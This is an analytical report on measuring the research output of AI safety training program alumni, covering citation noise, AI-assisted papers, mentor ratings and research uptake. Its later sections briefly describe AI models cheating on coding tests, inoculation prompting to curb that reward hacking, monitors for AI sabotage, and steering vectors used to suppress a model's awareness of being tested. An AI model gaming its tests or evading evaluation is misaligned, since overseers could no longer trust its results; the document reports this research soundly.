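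The 0.05 correlation doesn't show that citations are worthless. The conference accepted only a quarter of submissions, so accepted papers had a narrow range of scores, which pushes any correlation toward zero. The scores were also noisy, so the weak correlation could be due to flaws in the scores, in citations, or in both. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that half of the variation in a typical score, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

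The result is a bigger problem for the popular shortcut of counting papers at top conferences. Suppose two equally good alumni each submit three papers, and every paper has an even chance of acceptance. In 22% of cases, one of them will have at least two more acceptances than the other. Cortes and Lawrence warn against using such counts to judge individuals, especially people early in their careers, as most alumni of training programs are. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment at NeurIPS 2021, where again about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun its review.

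The other large body of evidence comes from the UK, where panels of experts periodically grade research from the country's universities. *The Metric Tide*, an independent review of the role of metrics in research assessment, included a study of how closely the panels' 2014 grades matched citations and other metrics. Critics of metrics often point to poor agreement in such comparisons, but *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* (2018) argues that agreement should be measured for whole institutions rather than single papers. Measured by institution, citations in some fields agreed with the panels about as well as the panels agreed with each other.

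Averaging helps with citation scores for the same reason that it helps with experts' scores. Suppose paper quality has a standard deviation of 1 within each institution, institutions' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, and a citation score equals quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between citation score and quality is then 0.49 for single papers, 0.71 for averages over 12 papers, and 0.93 for averages over 100 papers.

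A training cohort with a few dozen papers falls between the last two figures, so citations are much more useful for comparing cohorts than for comparing people. But averaging over papers only helps if the errors are independent. If a program's mentors all work on the same fashionable topic, the whole cohort gets the same boost in citations, and averaging won't remove it.

### Papers written with AI

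Evaluators can learn something about a researcher from a paper count because papers used to take a lot of work. AI has made many of them much easier to produce. Contaldi fitted a trend to arXiv submissions through November 2025 and found that submissions outside computer science were 17% above that trend over the following ten months. Mathematics submissions, again excluding papers also listed under computer science, rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. The rise above the trend followed the release of AI models that could carry out long tasks by themselves, and no earlier release had a comparable effect.

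For Contaldi's own paper, for example, an AI agent retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours. Contaldi estimates that this work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

Single-author papers also rose by about 70% in both mathematics and condensed matter physics between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Contaldi concludes that publication counts in the affected fields after late 2025 are not comparable with earlier ones. From October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, but *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported 42,000 new papers that October, about 50% more than a year before. Contaldi found that most of the growth in mathematics came from additional authors who each submitted one or two papers, and a cap does little to limit that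 kind of growth.

The categories for AI and for language research, where many AI safety papers appear, showed no break in 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because both were already growing by more than 40% a year, and alumni who do theoretical work may publish in mathematics. *An analysis of AI generated content* provides direct evidence from within AI safety. It used a detector called Pangram on submissions to a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of AI models' internal workings. Single-author papers and papers by people who were first author on more than one submission tended to contain more AI-generated text than average. Pangram measures writing style, so its results don't show whether AI also did the research.

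*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covered 1.1 million papers up to September 2024, also found that signs of AI writing were more common in papers whose first authors posted preprints frequently, and in crowded research areas. This is a problem for the first-author count, otherwise the best single measure for individuals, because AI may have inflated the highest counts most.

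It's less clear how much AI raises a given person's output. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared authors' output before and after their abstracts first showed signs of AI writing. Their output rose by 36% on arXiv and by 60% on a social science repository, relative to similar authors who showed no such signs. Critics whom Contaldi cites object to how the study dates the start of AI use. An author who posts four papers in a month has four chances of being flagged, so the supposed start tends to fall in a busy month, and the same method finds an increase even when the dates are fake. The data also stop in June 2024 and leave out core AI research. The effect for AI safety alumni today could be much smaller or larger than 36%.

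The finding about writing quality is more useful to an evaluator. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no sign of AI use, but less likely if they did. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to another machine learning conference. An evaluator who skims abstracts and favors the polished ones may now be favoring weaker papers.

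Bekkerman and colleagues are less concerned. They studied 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that vocabulary, structure and range of topics mostly followed existing trends after 2022. But their data end just as the surge Contaldi describes begins, and a paper can have a normal structure and many technical terms even if its experiment is worthless.

None of this justifies marking alumni down for using AI. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) compared health informatics papers with and without signs of AI assistance, in a set of 69,209 articles, and found similar visibility and impact. But evaluators do have to keep up with publishers' rules. NeurIPS (2026) required papers in its position paper track, which is for arguments rather than experiments, to be substantially human-written. arXiv has stopped accepting unpublished review articles in computer science.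 Antoniak (2026) estimates in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* that this could halve the number of papers in arXiv's Computers & Society category. AI governance work often belongs in that category, so an evaluator who searches only arXiv may now wrongly conclude that governance alumni have stopped writing.

The simplest correction is to compare alumni with other people publishing at the same time. Suppose a 2024 cohort averaged 1.5 papers per person and a 2026 cohort averages 2.1, while the output of similar researchers outside the program rose by 40% over the same period. Dividing 2.1 by 1.4 gives 1.5, so the newer cohort hasn't improved. For individuals, it's better to ask each alumnus for their three best papers and ignore the rest. Then somebody with twelve papers gains nothing from the other nine, and the evaluator has few enough papers to read them all.

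## Collecting ratings from mentors and employers

A mentor who meets a fellow every week for three months learns things that never appear in a paper, such as who thought of the key experiment and how many results turned out to be wrong when someone checked them. A program can collect this knowledge with a ten-minute form for each fellow. But mentors tend to score generously, and some benefit when their fellows score well.

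### Writing the form

The main mentor and at least one other person who has seen the work closely, such as a co-mentor, should each fill in the form. A second rating is worth collecting because supervisors often disagree. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples from ordinary workplaces and found an average correlation of 0.65 between two supervisors' ratings of the same person. If a single rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters who judge independently has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.65, the reliability is 0.79 for two raters and 0.85 for three.

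Nobody has published the equivalent figure for AI safety mentors. MATS could calculate it, since some of its fellows have evaluations from more than one mentor.

Alumni's ratings of their own work are a poor substitute for ratings from mentors and employers. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* found a correlation of only 0.22 between people's ratings of their own performance and their supervisors' ratings, across 115 samples.

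The best time to ask mentors for ratings is the last week of the program, when they have seen nearly finished work but don't yet know whether a conference will accept it. In winter 2023-24, MATS asked its mentors halfway through, about five weeks into the research. Their ratings could inform decisions about who should continue, but it was too early to judge most projects. Sending a second form a year later to whoever supervises the person by then would show whether the mentor's first impression lasted.

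The form should also ask about the qualities the evaluator wants to measure. MATS mentors now score fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, and MATS averages the four. Suppose Ruth, who tested the sabotage monitor, gets 8, 9, 6 and 6, while Declan, with his hand-picked prompts, gets 6, 5, 9 and 9. Both average 7.25. The average is reasonable for predicting who will make a good colleague at a safety organization, but it hides the difference in their research.

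For research quality, the form should ask separately about soundness, originality and usefulness, and describe what each score means. "8 out of 10 for soundness" could mean "better than most people I've worked with" to one mentor and "no complaints" to another. A described scale gives them less room to differ:

| Soundness | What the mentor has seen |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Reported results that failed when someone else checked them |
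| 2 | Ran the checks that the mentor asked for |
| 3 | Chose sensible checks without prompting |
| 4 | Regularly found flaws in their own work before anyone else did |
| 5 | Found serious flaws that experienced colleagues had missed |

Ruth gets at least a 3 on this scale and Declan gets a 1, whether the mentor is lenient or strict. The form should include space for an example, because a mentor who can't remember one probably shouldn't give a 5.

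Some qualities are harder to describe this way. For originality, it may be easier to ask how the person compares with everyone the mentor has supervised at the same career stage, and how many people that is. The number matters because being the best of 25 people is much stronger evidence than being the best of two.

Even with descriptions, some mentors will score more harshly than others. Suppose Ana gives her three fellows 9, 8 and 8 out of 10, while Piotr gives his 7, 6 and 5. Ana may be more generous, or she may have better fellows. Subtracting each mentor's average would remove the effect of generosity, but it would also remove any real difference between the groups. It is better to have both mentors score the same two sample projects. If Ana gives these 9 and 7 and Piotr gives them 7 and 5, she is about two points more generous, which accounts for all but 0.3 points of the 2.3-point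 gap between their fellows' average scores.

Shared samples matter more than they used to. MATS had about three participants per mentor in winter 2023-24, but it now has roughly 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort. Many mentors therefore score only one person, and we can't tell from that score alone whether a mentor rates generously.

### Scores from MATS mentors

In winter 2023-24, MATS asked mentors how strongly they believed each participant should receive further support to continue AI safety research. The average was 8.1 out of 10, which is weaker praise than it sounds because a 5 already meant that the mentor moderately preferred the person to continue.

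The previous cohort's mentors also gave an average rating of 8.1 on a similar question, where a 5 meant the mentor was on the fence. If mentors had paid close attention to the descriptions, the change in wording should have moved the average, unless a difference between the cohorts cancelled it out. In that earlier cohort, 46% of participants got a 9 or 10, 48% got a 7 or 8, and 6% got a lower rating. One mentor later commented that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, but other mentors may give a 7 to someone they feel lukewarm about.

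Mentors in winter 2023-24 also scored participants' technical skill, knowledge of the field, research taste (judgment about what to work on and when to stop) and understanding of how their work would reduce risk. These scores averaged between 6.9 and 7.4, about a point lower than the score for continued support. Even these were generous. A 5 for technical skill meant average for a researcher in that area. Taken literally, the mean of 7.4 would put the typical participant well above the typical researcher, even though almost half of the participants were still students.

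MATS also asked mentors what each participant could likely achieve within a year if they wanted to. Mentors evaluated 56 of the cohort's 63 participants. They thought that 43 of these 56 (77%) could write a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 (41%) could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 9 (16%) could found a new AI safety research organization. The share of the whole cohort who could write such a paper would be between 68% and 79%, depending on how many of the other seven could.

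If mentors are asked whether someone could publish, nobody can check their answers against what happened, because someone who didn't publish might not have wanted to. It would be better to ask for the probability that the person will have a first-author paper at one of five named conferences within 18 months. If a mentor says 70% for each of ten people and only three succeed, the evaluator learns how much to lower that mentor's other estimates.

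The later cohorts have averages of the four current scores. The figures below come from MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, part of the unsigned May 2026 analysis.

| Cohort | People rated | Mean | Middle half of scores | Scored 8 or higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.0 | 95 | 7.20 | 6.38 to 8.12 | 22% |
| 7.0 | 76 | 7.34 | 6.50 to 8.00 | 33% |
| 8.0 | 106 | 7.16 | 6.56 to 7.75 | 25% |
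| 9.0 | 93 | 7.52 | 6.75 to 8.25 | 40% |

(One figure for cohort 6.0 must be wrong. If the top quarter starts at 8.12, at least a quarter of the cohort scored 8 or higher.)

These means are lower than 8.1 because the question is different. The closest comparison in the winter 2023-24 data is the average across the four qualities, which was 7.1.

The rise in the average rating from 7.16 in cohort 8.0 to 7.52 in cohort 9.0 is larger than chance alone would usually produce, but the mentors also changed. In an online discussion, a critic of MATS suggested that ratings were rising because the program had recruited more mentors who mainly wanted machine learning skill, and had found fellows who had it. A MATS representative agreed that a growing number of mentors care more about research execution than about knowledge of AI safety strategy. The average could therefore have risen because fellows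 better matched what their mentors wanted, without any change in the fellows' research.

Generous scores can still separate people as long as they vary, since adding two points to everybody's score wouldn't change anyone's rank. But half of cohort 9.0 scored within a band of 1.5 points, which is narrow compared with the likely error. If a mentor's rating has the 0.65 reliability found in ordinary workplaces, and scores follow a bell curve, someone with an 8.25 is truly better than someone with a 6.75 about 90% of the time. Someone with a 7.75 is truly better than someone with a 7.25 only about 67% of the time. An evaluator can use ratings like these to pick out the top and bottom quarters of a cohort, but shouldn't rank the people in between.

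### Whether mentors are rating one quality or several

MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variance between people. A single combination captured 62% of the variance in cohort 6.0, 60% in 7.0, 66% in 8.0 and 69% in 9.0.

These shares are less impressive than they sound, because even four unrelated scores would give 25%. Suppose we rescale each score to have a variance of 1, so the total is 4, and every pair of scores has the same correlation *r*. The sum of the four scores has a variance of 4 + 12*r*. Principal component analysis scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which divides this by 4 and leaves 1 + 3*r*. The share of the total is therefore:

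share = (1 + 3*r*)/4, or *r* = (4 × share − 1)/3

Shares of 60% to 69% correspond to average correlations of 0.47 to 0.59. A fellow who scores one standard deviation above average on one quality typically scores about half a standard deviation above average on each of the others.

MATS concluded that mentors mostly rate people on one overall scale, and warned against reading much into the second component. It said this component explains 10% to 15% of the variance, but its own table shows 21% to 23%. If all the correlations in cohort 9.0 were equal, the second, third and fourth components would each explain about 10%, but they explain 21%, 6% and 4%. All four scores also have similar weights in the first component, which together with these shares implies that the scores form two pairs. If *a* is the correlation within a pair and *b* the correlation between pairs, the first two components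 explain (1 + *a* + 2*b*)/4 and (1 + *a* − 2*b*)/4 of the variance. Shares of 69% and 21% give *a* = 0.80 and *b* = 0.48.

The published figures don't show which scores group together. The obvious guess is that domain skill groups with research execution, and AI safety knowledge with mission alignment. If so, an evaluator interested in research quality should average the scores for domain skill and research execution, and report the other two separately.

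MATS attributes the correlation between the scores to the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences each score. But the abilities themselves may be correlated. Someone who has spent two years on AI safety research will probably know the field better, run better experiments and care more about the subject than someone who arrived last month. Either explanation would produce the correlations that MATS found, so its analysis can't distinguish between them.

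Evidence from other workplaces suggests that both are partly right. *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?* (Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones, 2005) pooled 90 years of studies and estimated that halo inflates the correlations between a supervisor's ratings of different qualities by 33%. With halo and three other kinds of error removed, a general factor still accounted for 60% of the variance. If halo inflates MATS ratings by the same amount, the true average correlations would be between 0.35 and 0.44, and one component would still capture 51% to 58% of the variance. This adjustment is rough, since mentoring a researcher for three months isn't much like supervising an employee. *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance* (Viswesvaran and Ones, 2000) noted that halo alone can't explain the general factor and that researchers don't agree on what does.

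Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues report less encouraging results in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*. In two samples of supervisor ratings, over 49% of the variance depended on who gave the rating, a little over 27% reflected general performance, and only 1% to 11% reflected the separate qualities on the form. Some of the differences between raters may be real, though, because one supervisor might see an employee with clients while another sees them managing deliveries. Likewise, a mentor who reads a fellow's code and one who only reads drafts could reasonably give different scores.

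MATS could test the halo explanation on fellows with two mentors by correlating the first mentor's scores for research execution with the second mentor's scores for AI safety knowledge. If that correlation were 0.1, while a single mentor's scores for the two qualities correlated at 0.5, halo would explain most of the 0.5. If the correlation between mentors were also near 0.5, halo would explain very little, provided the mentors hadn't discussed the fellows beforehand. The published analysis averaged the evaluations of any fellow who had more than one, so it couldn't make this comparison.

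### A coding test that predicted admission but not ratings

Applicants to cohorts 7.0 to 9.0 took a coding test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared their scores with admission decisions and mentor ratings.

| Cohort | Chance that an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one | Rank correlation with mentor ratings | Fellows in the correlation |
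| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.0 | 71% | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 70% | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 78% | +0.02 | 71 |

The test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. Across the three cohorts combined, the correlation between test scores and mentor ratings was about −0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.14. MATS took this as strong evidence against using the test in selection.

Another possible explanation is that mentors rated only people the program had admitted. An applicant with a mediocre coding score usually needed some other strength to get in, such as research experience, while a brilliant coder could get in without it. Among fellows, the weaker coders therefore tend to be stronger in other ways, which can hide a real benefit of coding skill.

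In a simple model, selection could hide a modest relationship between coding scores and later performance, but not a strong one. Suppose that among all applicants, performance correlates at 0.2 with coding scores and at 0.5 with research experience, and that the scores and experience are unrelated to each other. The program admits the top tenth on a combination that gives experience slightly more than twice the weight of coding. Coding scores then predict admission about as well as they did at MATS, but their correlation with performance among the people admitted is only 0.02. If the correlation among applicants were 0.3 instead, the correlation among those admitted would be 0.12, which is too high to be consistent with the MATS data.

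Coding scores correlated negatively with mission alignment scores in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). This seems to be an effect of admissions, since a program may admit excellent coders who care a bit less about AI safety, and being good at coding is unlikely to make people care less.

PhD programs face the same difficulty. In *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017) found that scores on the GRE, a standard admissions test, didn't help predict how many first-author papers students at Vanderbilt University would publish, but the study could only include students Vanderbilt had admitted.

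The rest of the MATS application predicted ratings somewhat better. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the measured features together explained 8% of the variance in ratings for cohort 7.0, 34% for 8.0 and 26% for 9.0. MATS again fitted and tested the model on the same people, which inflates these figures. For cohort 7.0, with about five features and 57 people, chance alone would explain about 9%.

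### Sixty first impressions

Mentors' opinions can also turn out to be wrong years later. There is very little evidence on how often this happens, but *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) includes the results of one anonymous senior researcher's attempt to find out. The researcher listed people they had met before 2021 who were junior or new to the field, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, and then scored how promising each seemed now, often after looking up what the person had done since. Sixty of those listed were junior people already motivated by AI safety.

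On a ten-point scale, the average change for these 60 was 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The average shows only that the researcher wasn't too optimistic or pessimistic overall. Whether the early scores ranked people roughly correctly depends on how the 1.37 compares with the spread of the scores. If early and later scores have the same standard deviation *s*, their correlation is 1 − 1.37²/(2*s*²). The researcher said most scores were between 5 and 8, so *s* was probably between 1 and 1.5. The correlation would be a respectable 0.58 if *s* was 1.5, but only 0.06 if *s* was 1, which would make the first impressions almost useless for ranking people.

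The two people the researcher now rated highest had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". If a few people produce most of the value, as many in the field believe, mistakes like these do the most harm.

The researcher pointed out that the early scores were guesses from memory. Someone who knows that a person went on to do excellent work tends to remember having been impressed, which makes first impressions look more accurate than they were. The researcher had also typically met each person only once, so a mentor should judge better after three months. Some of the 1.37 must be real change, since people improve at different rates. A program can avoid the memory problem by storing mentors' ratings with a date and asking the same mentors again two years later, without showing them their earlier answers.

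In the same post, Beth Barnes, who then ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, described feeling very uncertain about candidates even after extended work trials. Their performance seemed to depend heavily on whether they worked from the office and how much attention Barnes had put into managing them. Mentor ratings have the same weakness, because a fellow with a busy mentor may do worse work and get a low score for it.

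### What mentors stand to gain

MATS uses mentors' endorsements to help decide who gets an extension, and the 8.1 average came from asking mentors whether MATS or grantmakers should keep supporting the person. A mentor who says yes may get several more months of help on a project, and some MATS mentors named progress on their own projects as a benefit of mentoring. This incentive may partly explain why scores for continued support were a point higher than scores for the qualities that were supposed to justify it.

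Mentors also choose their own fellows, so giving a low rating amounts to admitting a mistake. They often coauthor the work they judge. For winter 2024-25, MATS decided how many fellows each returning mentor would get based partly on ratings by earlier fellows. A mentor who wants a larger group next time therefore has a reason to keep current fellows happy, especially if they can see their scores.

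MATS has noted that participants can be reluctant to tell mentors about problems when those mentors will evaluate them. A mentor may therefore never hear that a participant lost two weeks to a bug or that a result stopped holding up.

The simplest protection against inflated ratings is to collect two sets. The first goes to whoever decides on extensions and funding. The second goes only to the evaluator, after those decisions, with a promise that nobody will use it to make decisions about the fellow or the mentor. If the confidential ratings are much lower, the evaluator can estimate roughly how much the stakes inflated the first set. It also helps to add a second rater with no stake in the project, although a program's own staff want its alumni to look good too.

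### Asking employers

Employers work with alumni for longer than mentors do and bear the consequences of mistakes, so their ratings should be some of the best evidence available. However, no AI safety training program appears to have published any employer ratings. The existing evidence is about what employers want to know before they hire someone.

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate themselves, or to a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. They considered this much more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. They found generic academic references of little value because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some wanted fellows to leave programs with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste,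 speed, communication and independence.

The employers MATS interviewed also said that three-month projects are often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. This is a serious limitation of mentor ratings, since independence matters so much for what alumni do next. However, these are employers' beliefs about hiring, and MATS didn't check whether the people with the best references went on to do the best research.

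MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* provides a little evidence on whether references from inside the field are more informative. In cohort 9.0, mentors later gave an average rating of 7.65 to the 32 fellows who had a referee from an AI safety organization, and 7.31 to the other 54. A gap that small could easily be chance, and knowing the referee type did not improve predictions once MATS accounted for application reviewers' scores. The analysis looked only at where referees worked, not at how warmly they recommended the fellows.

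An evaluator who wants employer ratings will have to collect them, with each alumnus's permission. Twelve months after someone starts a job, their supervisor could fill in the same described scales as the mentor and answer two more questions:

- Compared with others you have hired at this level, where does this person's research rank, and out of how many?
- What is the most useful piece of research they have done here, and what did your team do differently because of it?

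The second question may also turn up internal work that no search would find.

The main problem with employer ratings will be coverage. Suppose that 40 people from a cohort of 60 have a research supervisor a year after the program. Ten of them still work with their program mentor, whose opinion the evaluator already has. If supervisors reply for half of the other 30, the evaluator gets new ratings for 15 people, a quarter of the cohort. Those 15 won't include alumni who work independently or who failed to find a research job. Employer ratings are therefore more useful for checking mentors' judgments of those 15 people than for scoring the whole cohort.

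### Whether supervisors can predict later papers

The best evidence that supervisors' ratings are predictive comes from a study of biomedical PhD students. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) followed 280 students who entered the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. Each applicant had three recommenders, typically supervisors of their earlier research, who each wrote a letter and gave the applicant one of five grades, from "exceptional" to "below average".

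| Average grade from three recommenders (1 = exceptional) | Students | Mean first-author papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 1.33 | 78 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 62 | 1.15 |
| Worse than 2 | 38 | 1.13 |

The other 73 students with complete ratings averaged 1.67, and their output didn't differ significantly from the top group's. Test scores, college grades and months of research experience had no detectable relationship with later papers. Neither did scores from 30-minute interviews with about five faculty members, though these were available for only 142 students.

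These recommenders were also generous, giving an average grade of 1.74. But the form had several positive grades, so they could still distinguish an outstanding student from a very good one. Hall and colleagues suggest that a recommender will write a positive letter for anyone above average but save the top grade for a few. A program whose mentors give nearly everyone a 7 or 8 could likewise put most of the points on its scale above "good".

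The prediction is much too weak to use for judging individuals. Within the top group, the number of papers had a standard deviation of 1.6, about twice the gap between that group and the others. The study also counted papers without assessing their quality, and it excluded everyone the university rejected.

The recommenders made their judgments before the PhD began, so they weren't rating the work that produced the papers. This is an advantage over comparing mentors' ratings with papers from the same program. *Publication activities of German junior researchers in academic medicine* found that doctoral grades in a Munich medical faculty predicted later publications, but the faculty gave its top grades only to theses that were published or publishable, so the grades partly reflected publication already. Mentors' ratings have the same problem if a mentor raises a fellow's score because their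 joint paper is going well.

*Do successful PhD outcomes reflect the research environment rather than academic ability?* found that the supervisory team and having a scholarship were the strongest and most consistent factors in how well PhD students did, while most measures of the students' own ability were unrelated to how much they published. If highly rated alumni join better teams, their later papers will make the ratings look more accurate than they were. A fairer test would compare alumni who joined similar teams and count only papers written without the mentor who rated them. Few cohorts are large enough for that, so programs would have to use the same form for several years and pool the results.

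## Tracing who uses the work

Uptake means that other people use a piece of research in their own research, products, evaluations or policy. It can be more convincing than a mentor's praise, because a mentor loses nothing by giving a generous rating, while a team that builds on a bad result wastes weeks of its own work.

Some forms of uptake commit the user to much more than others. The list below orders them from weakest to strongest, using Ruth's test set for sabotage monitors as the example.

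| Form of uptake | What it could look like for Ruth |
| --- | --- |
| Passing citation | A paper lists her tests among related work |
| Reuse of code or data | A student runs her tests on a new monitor |
| Replication | Another group repeats her experiment and gets the same result |
| Extension by an independent group | A university lab adapts the tests to other kinds of sabotage |
| Use in a developer's evaluations or training | Two AI companies run the tests and redesign their monitors |
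| Use in policy | A regulator asks companies to report their results on the tests |

This order reflects how much depends on the work, not how sound it is. A regulator might copy a test from a summary without checking it. A failed replication is also a form of uptake, and it is better evidence about soundness than ten policy documents are. The evaluator should therefore note whether each user confirmed, narrowed or contradicted the original result.

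### From the output to the user

The evaluator should choose which outputs to trace before looking for users, because starting from known users favors famous papers. It's best to trace two sets and report them separately. A random sample of outputs shows how much of the cohort's work gets used, and the piece each alumnus considers their best shows how far the strongest work has spread.

For each output, the evaluator lists the title, the names of any method or dataset, the address of the code, and every surname the authors have published under. They then search four kinds of sources:

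- **Papers.** The methods section of a citing paper usually shows whether its authors used the work or only mentioned it.
- **Code repositories.** The evaluator searches other people's code for the dataset's file names. A copy of the repository with a new experiment in it is evidence of use, but an untouched copy isn't.
- **System cards and risk reports.** In these, AI companies describe how they trained and tested a model. The acknowledgments and footnotes matter as much as the main text.
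- **Policy documents.** These include laws, official guidance, consultation responses and think tank reports.

System cards can also reveal users outside the company that publishes them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model Claude Opus 4.5 includes findings from the UK AI Security Institute, which had built its own testing software on top of Petri, an open-source tool. If an alumnus had worked on such a tool, a search of academic papers alone could miss the institute's use of it.

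The next step is to ask the supposed user what they used the work for and what they would have done without it. If a company would have written much the same tests in a week, Ruth saved it a week. If nobody there had suspected a problem with long files, her contribution was much larger. People tend to be polite about a colleague's research, so the evaluator should also ask for evidence of something that changed, such as a revised test or a decision to delay a launch.

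Each use then gets one row in a spreadsheet, which records who used the work, when and how they used it, what changed as a result, and a link to the evidence. Another column records whether the user shares an author, employer or training program with the original team. The date is easy to neglect, but it can reverse the conclusion, as one of the two cases below shows.

### Contrastive activation addition

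Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, described a way to change a language model's behavior while it runs, without retraining it. They took questions with two possible answers, one showing a behavior and one showing its opposite. They ran the model on both versions and recorded its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) at the answer letter. For *N* questions, with activations *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ for the two answers, the steering vector is:

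*v* = (1/*N*) × Σ(*a*⁺ − *a*⁻)

Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model writes should produce more of the behavior, and subtracting it should produce less. In one version of Llama 2, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of a corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45.

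The paper's link to MATS is easy to miss because the first page gives Nina Panickssery's employer as Anthropic and only the acknowledgments mention the program, thanking the MATS team for supporting the project. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Alumni*, which preserves part of the program's alumni page, confirms that Panickssery is an alumna and lists the paper among alumni outputs. Later papers cite the work under two surnames, Rimsky and Panickssery, so a search for only one would miss some users.

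The most informative early users were Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They worked at University College London and the research group FAR AI, and none had worked on the original paper. They applied the method to 40 datasets and added a second model. As in the original study, steering worked best at about the same layer for most behaviors. But its effect varied a lot between individual questions, and for several datasets it pushed the model in the wrong direction on almost half of the inputs. The effect also depended on irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer was labeled A or B, even though the team had balanced the labels.

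This counts as both a replication and an extension, and it narrows the original claim. The 2023 results already contained a hint of a problem, because adding the sycophancy vector to the larger model slightly lowered its sycophancy score, from 0.63 to 0.60.

People were still testing the method three years later. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) extended it to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) used it to study why steering fails. Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reused the original refusal and hallucination datasets and tested the method on four models.

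Raj asked how strongly a model can be steered before it gets worse at other things. For each behavior, Raj chose the strength that changed the behavior most while keeping losses on three ability tests within a limit, then checked those settings on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings still changed the behavior and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% for a limit of three points. Panickssery and colleagues had concluded that the method did little damage to general ability, and Raj's results suggest that this depends on how much damage the user will tolerate. But Raj also found that the learned vectors worked much better than random ones of the same size, which supports the method's central idea.

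The evidence that AI companies use the method is weaker. Anthropic tested how Claude Opus 4.5 would behave if it were less aware of being tested. It recorded the model's activations for prompts indicating a test and prompts indicating no test, subtracted one set from the other, and used the resulting vectors to suppress that awareness. This closely resembles contrastive activation addition, and three of the method's six authors listed Anthropic as their employer. But Anthropic's description of these vectors doesn't cite the paper, and the idea of subtracting activations is older. Alexander Turner, one of the six, had previously led work on a version that used a single pair of prompts. An evaluator should record this as a possible use and ask Anthropic whether it used the method.

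### Inoculation prompting

Developers sometimes have to train a model on examples that teach a useful skill and a bad habit together, such as working code that cheats on its tests. In *Inoculation Prompting* (October 2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tried to prevent the bad habit by adding an instruction to cheat to each training prompt. A model that already cheats when asked learns little more about cheating from these examples. When the developer removes the instruction after training, the model cheats much less than if it had been trained without it. Across four settings, this method reduced the bad behavior without much loss of the useful skill.

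Two of the eleven authors were Anthropic Fellows, five were from MATS, two were Anthropic staff, and two worked elsewhere.

Anthropic says it uses inoculation prompting in training, which is close to the strongest form of uptake. In the Claude Opus 4.5 system card (November 2025), it cited the paper and said it was using the technique on a significant subset of its coding environments. In the Claude Opus 4.6 risk report, it said it used the technique in its "highest-risk settings" and linked to the blog post by Wichers and colleagues.

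According to the same system card, Anthropic had been using inoculation prompting since it trained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, five months before the paper came out. The published paper can't have caused that first use, so Anthropic's use of the technique doesn't show that alumni invented it. Perhaps early results reached the company's training team through the two staff authors, or perhaps the company already used the technique and the Fellows tested it in public. Those two authors would probably know, and the answer makes a large difference to how much credit the alumni deserve.

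Anthropic uses the technique in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, but the paper did not test this. Wichers and colleagues trained models to imitate fixed examples and listed reinforcement learning as a question for future work.

While the alumni were working on the idea, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) also studied it in *Inoculation Prompting* and came up with the name, as Wichers and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic cites both papers in the same footnote. Without the alumni's work, the idea would still have become public that month, but with fewer tests of it.

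It's also hard to tell how much inoculation prompting changed the models. On coding tasks that tend to provoke cheating, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 14% of the time and the later Claude Opus 4.5 cheated 0%. But Anthropic trained both models after it began using inoculation prompting, so something else probably explains at least part of the improvement.

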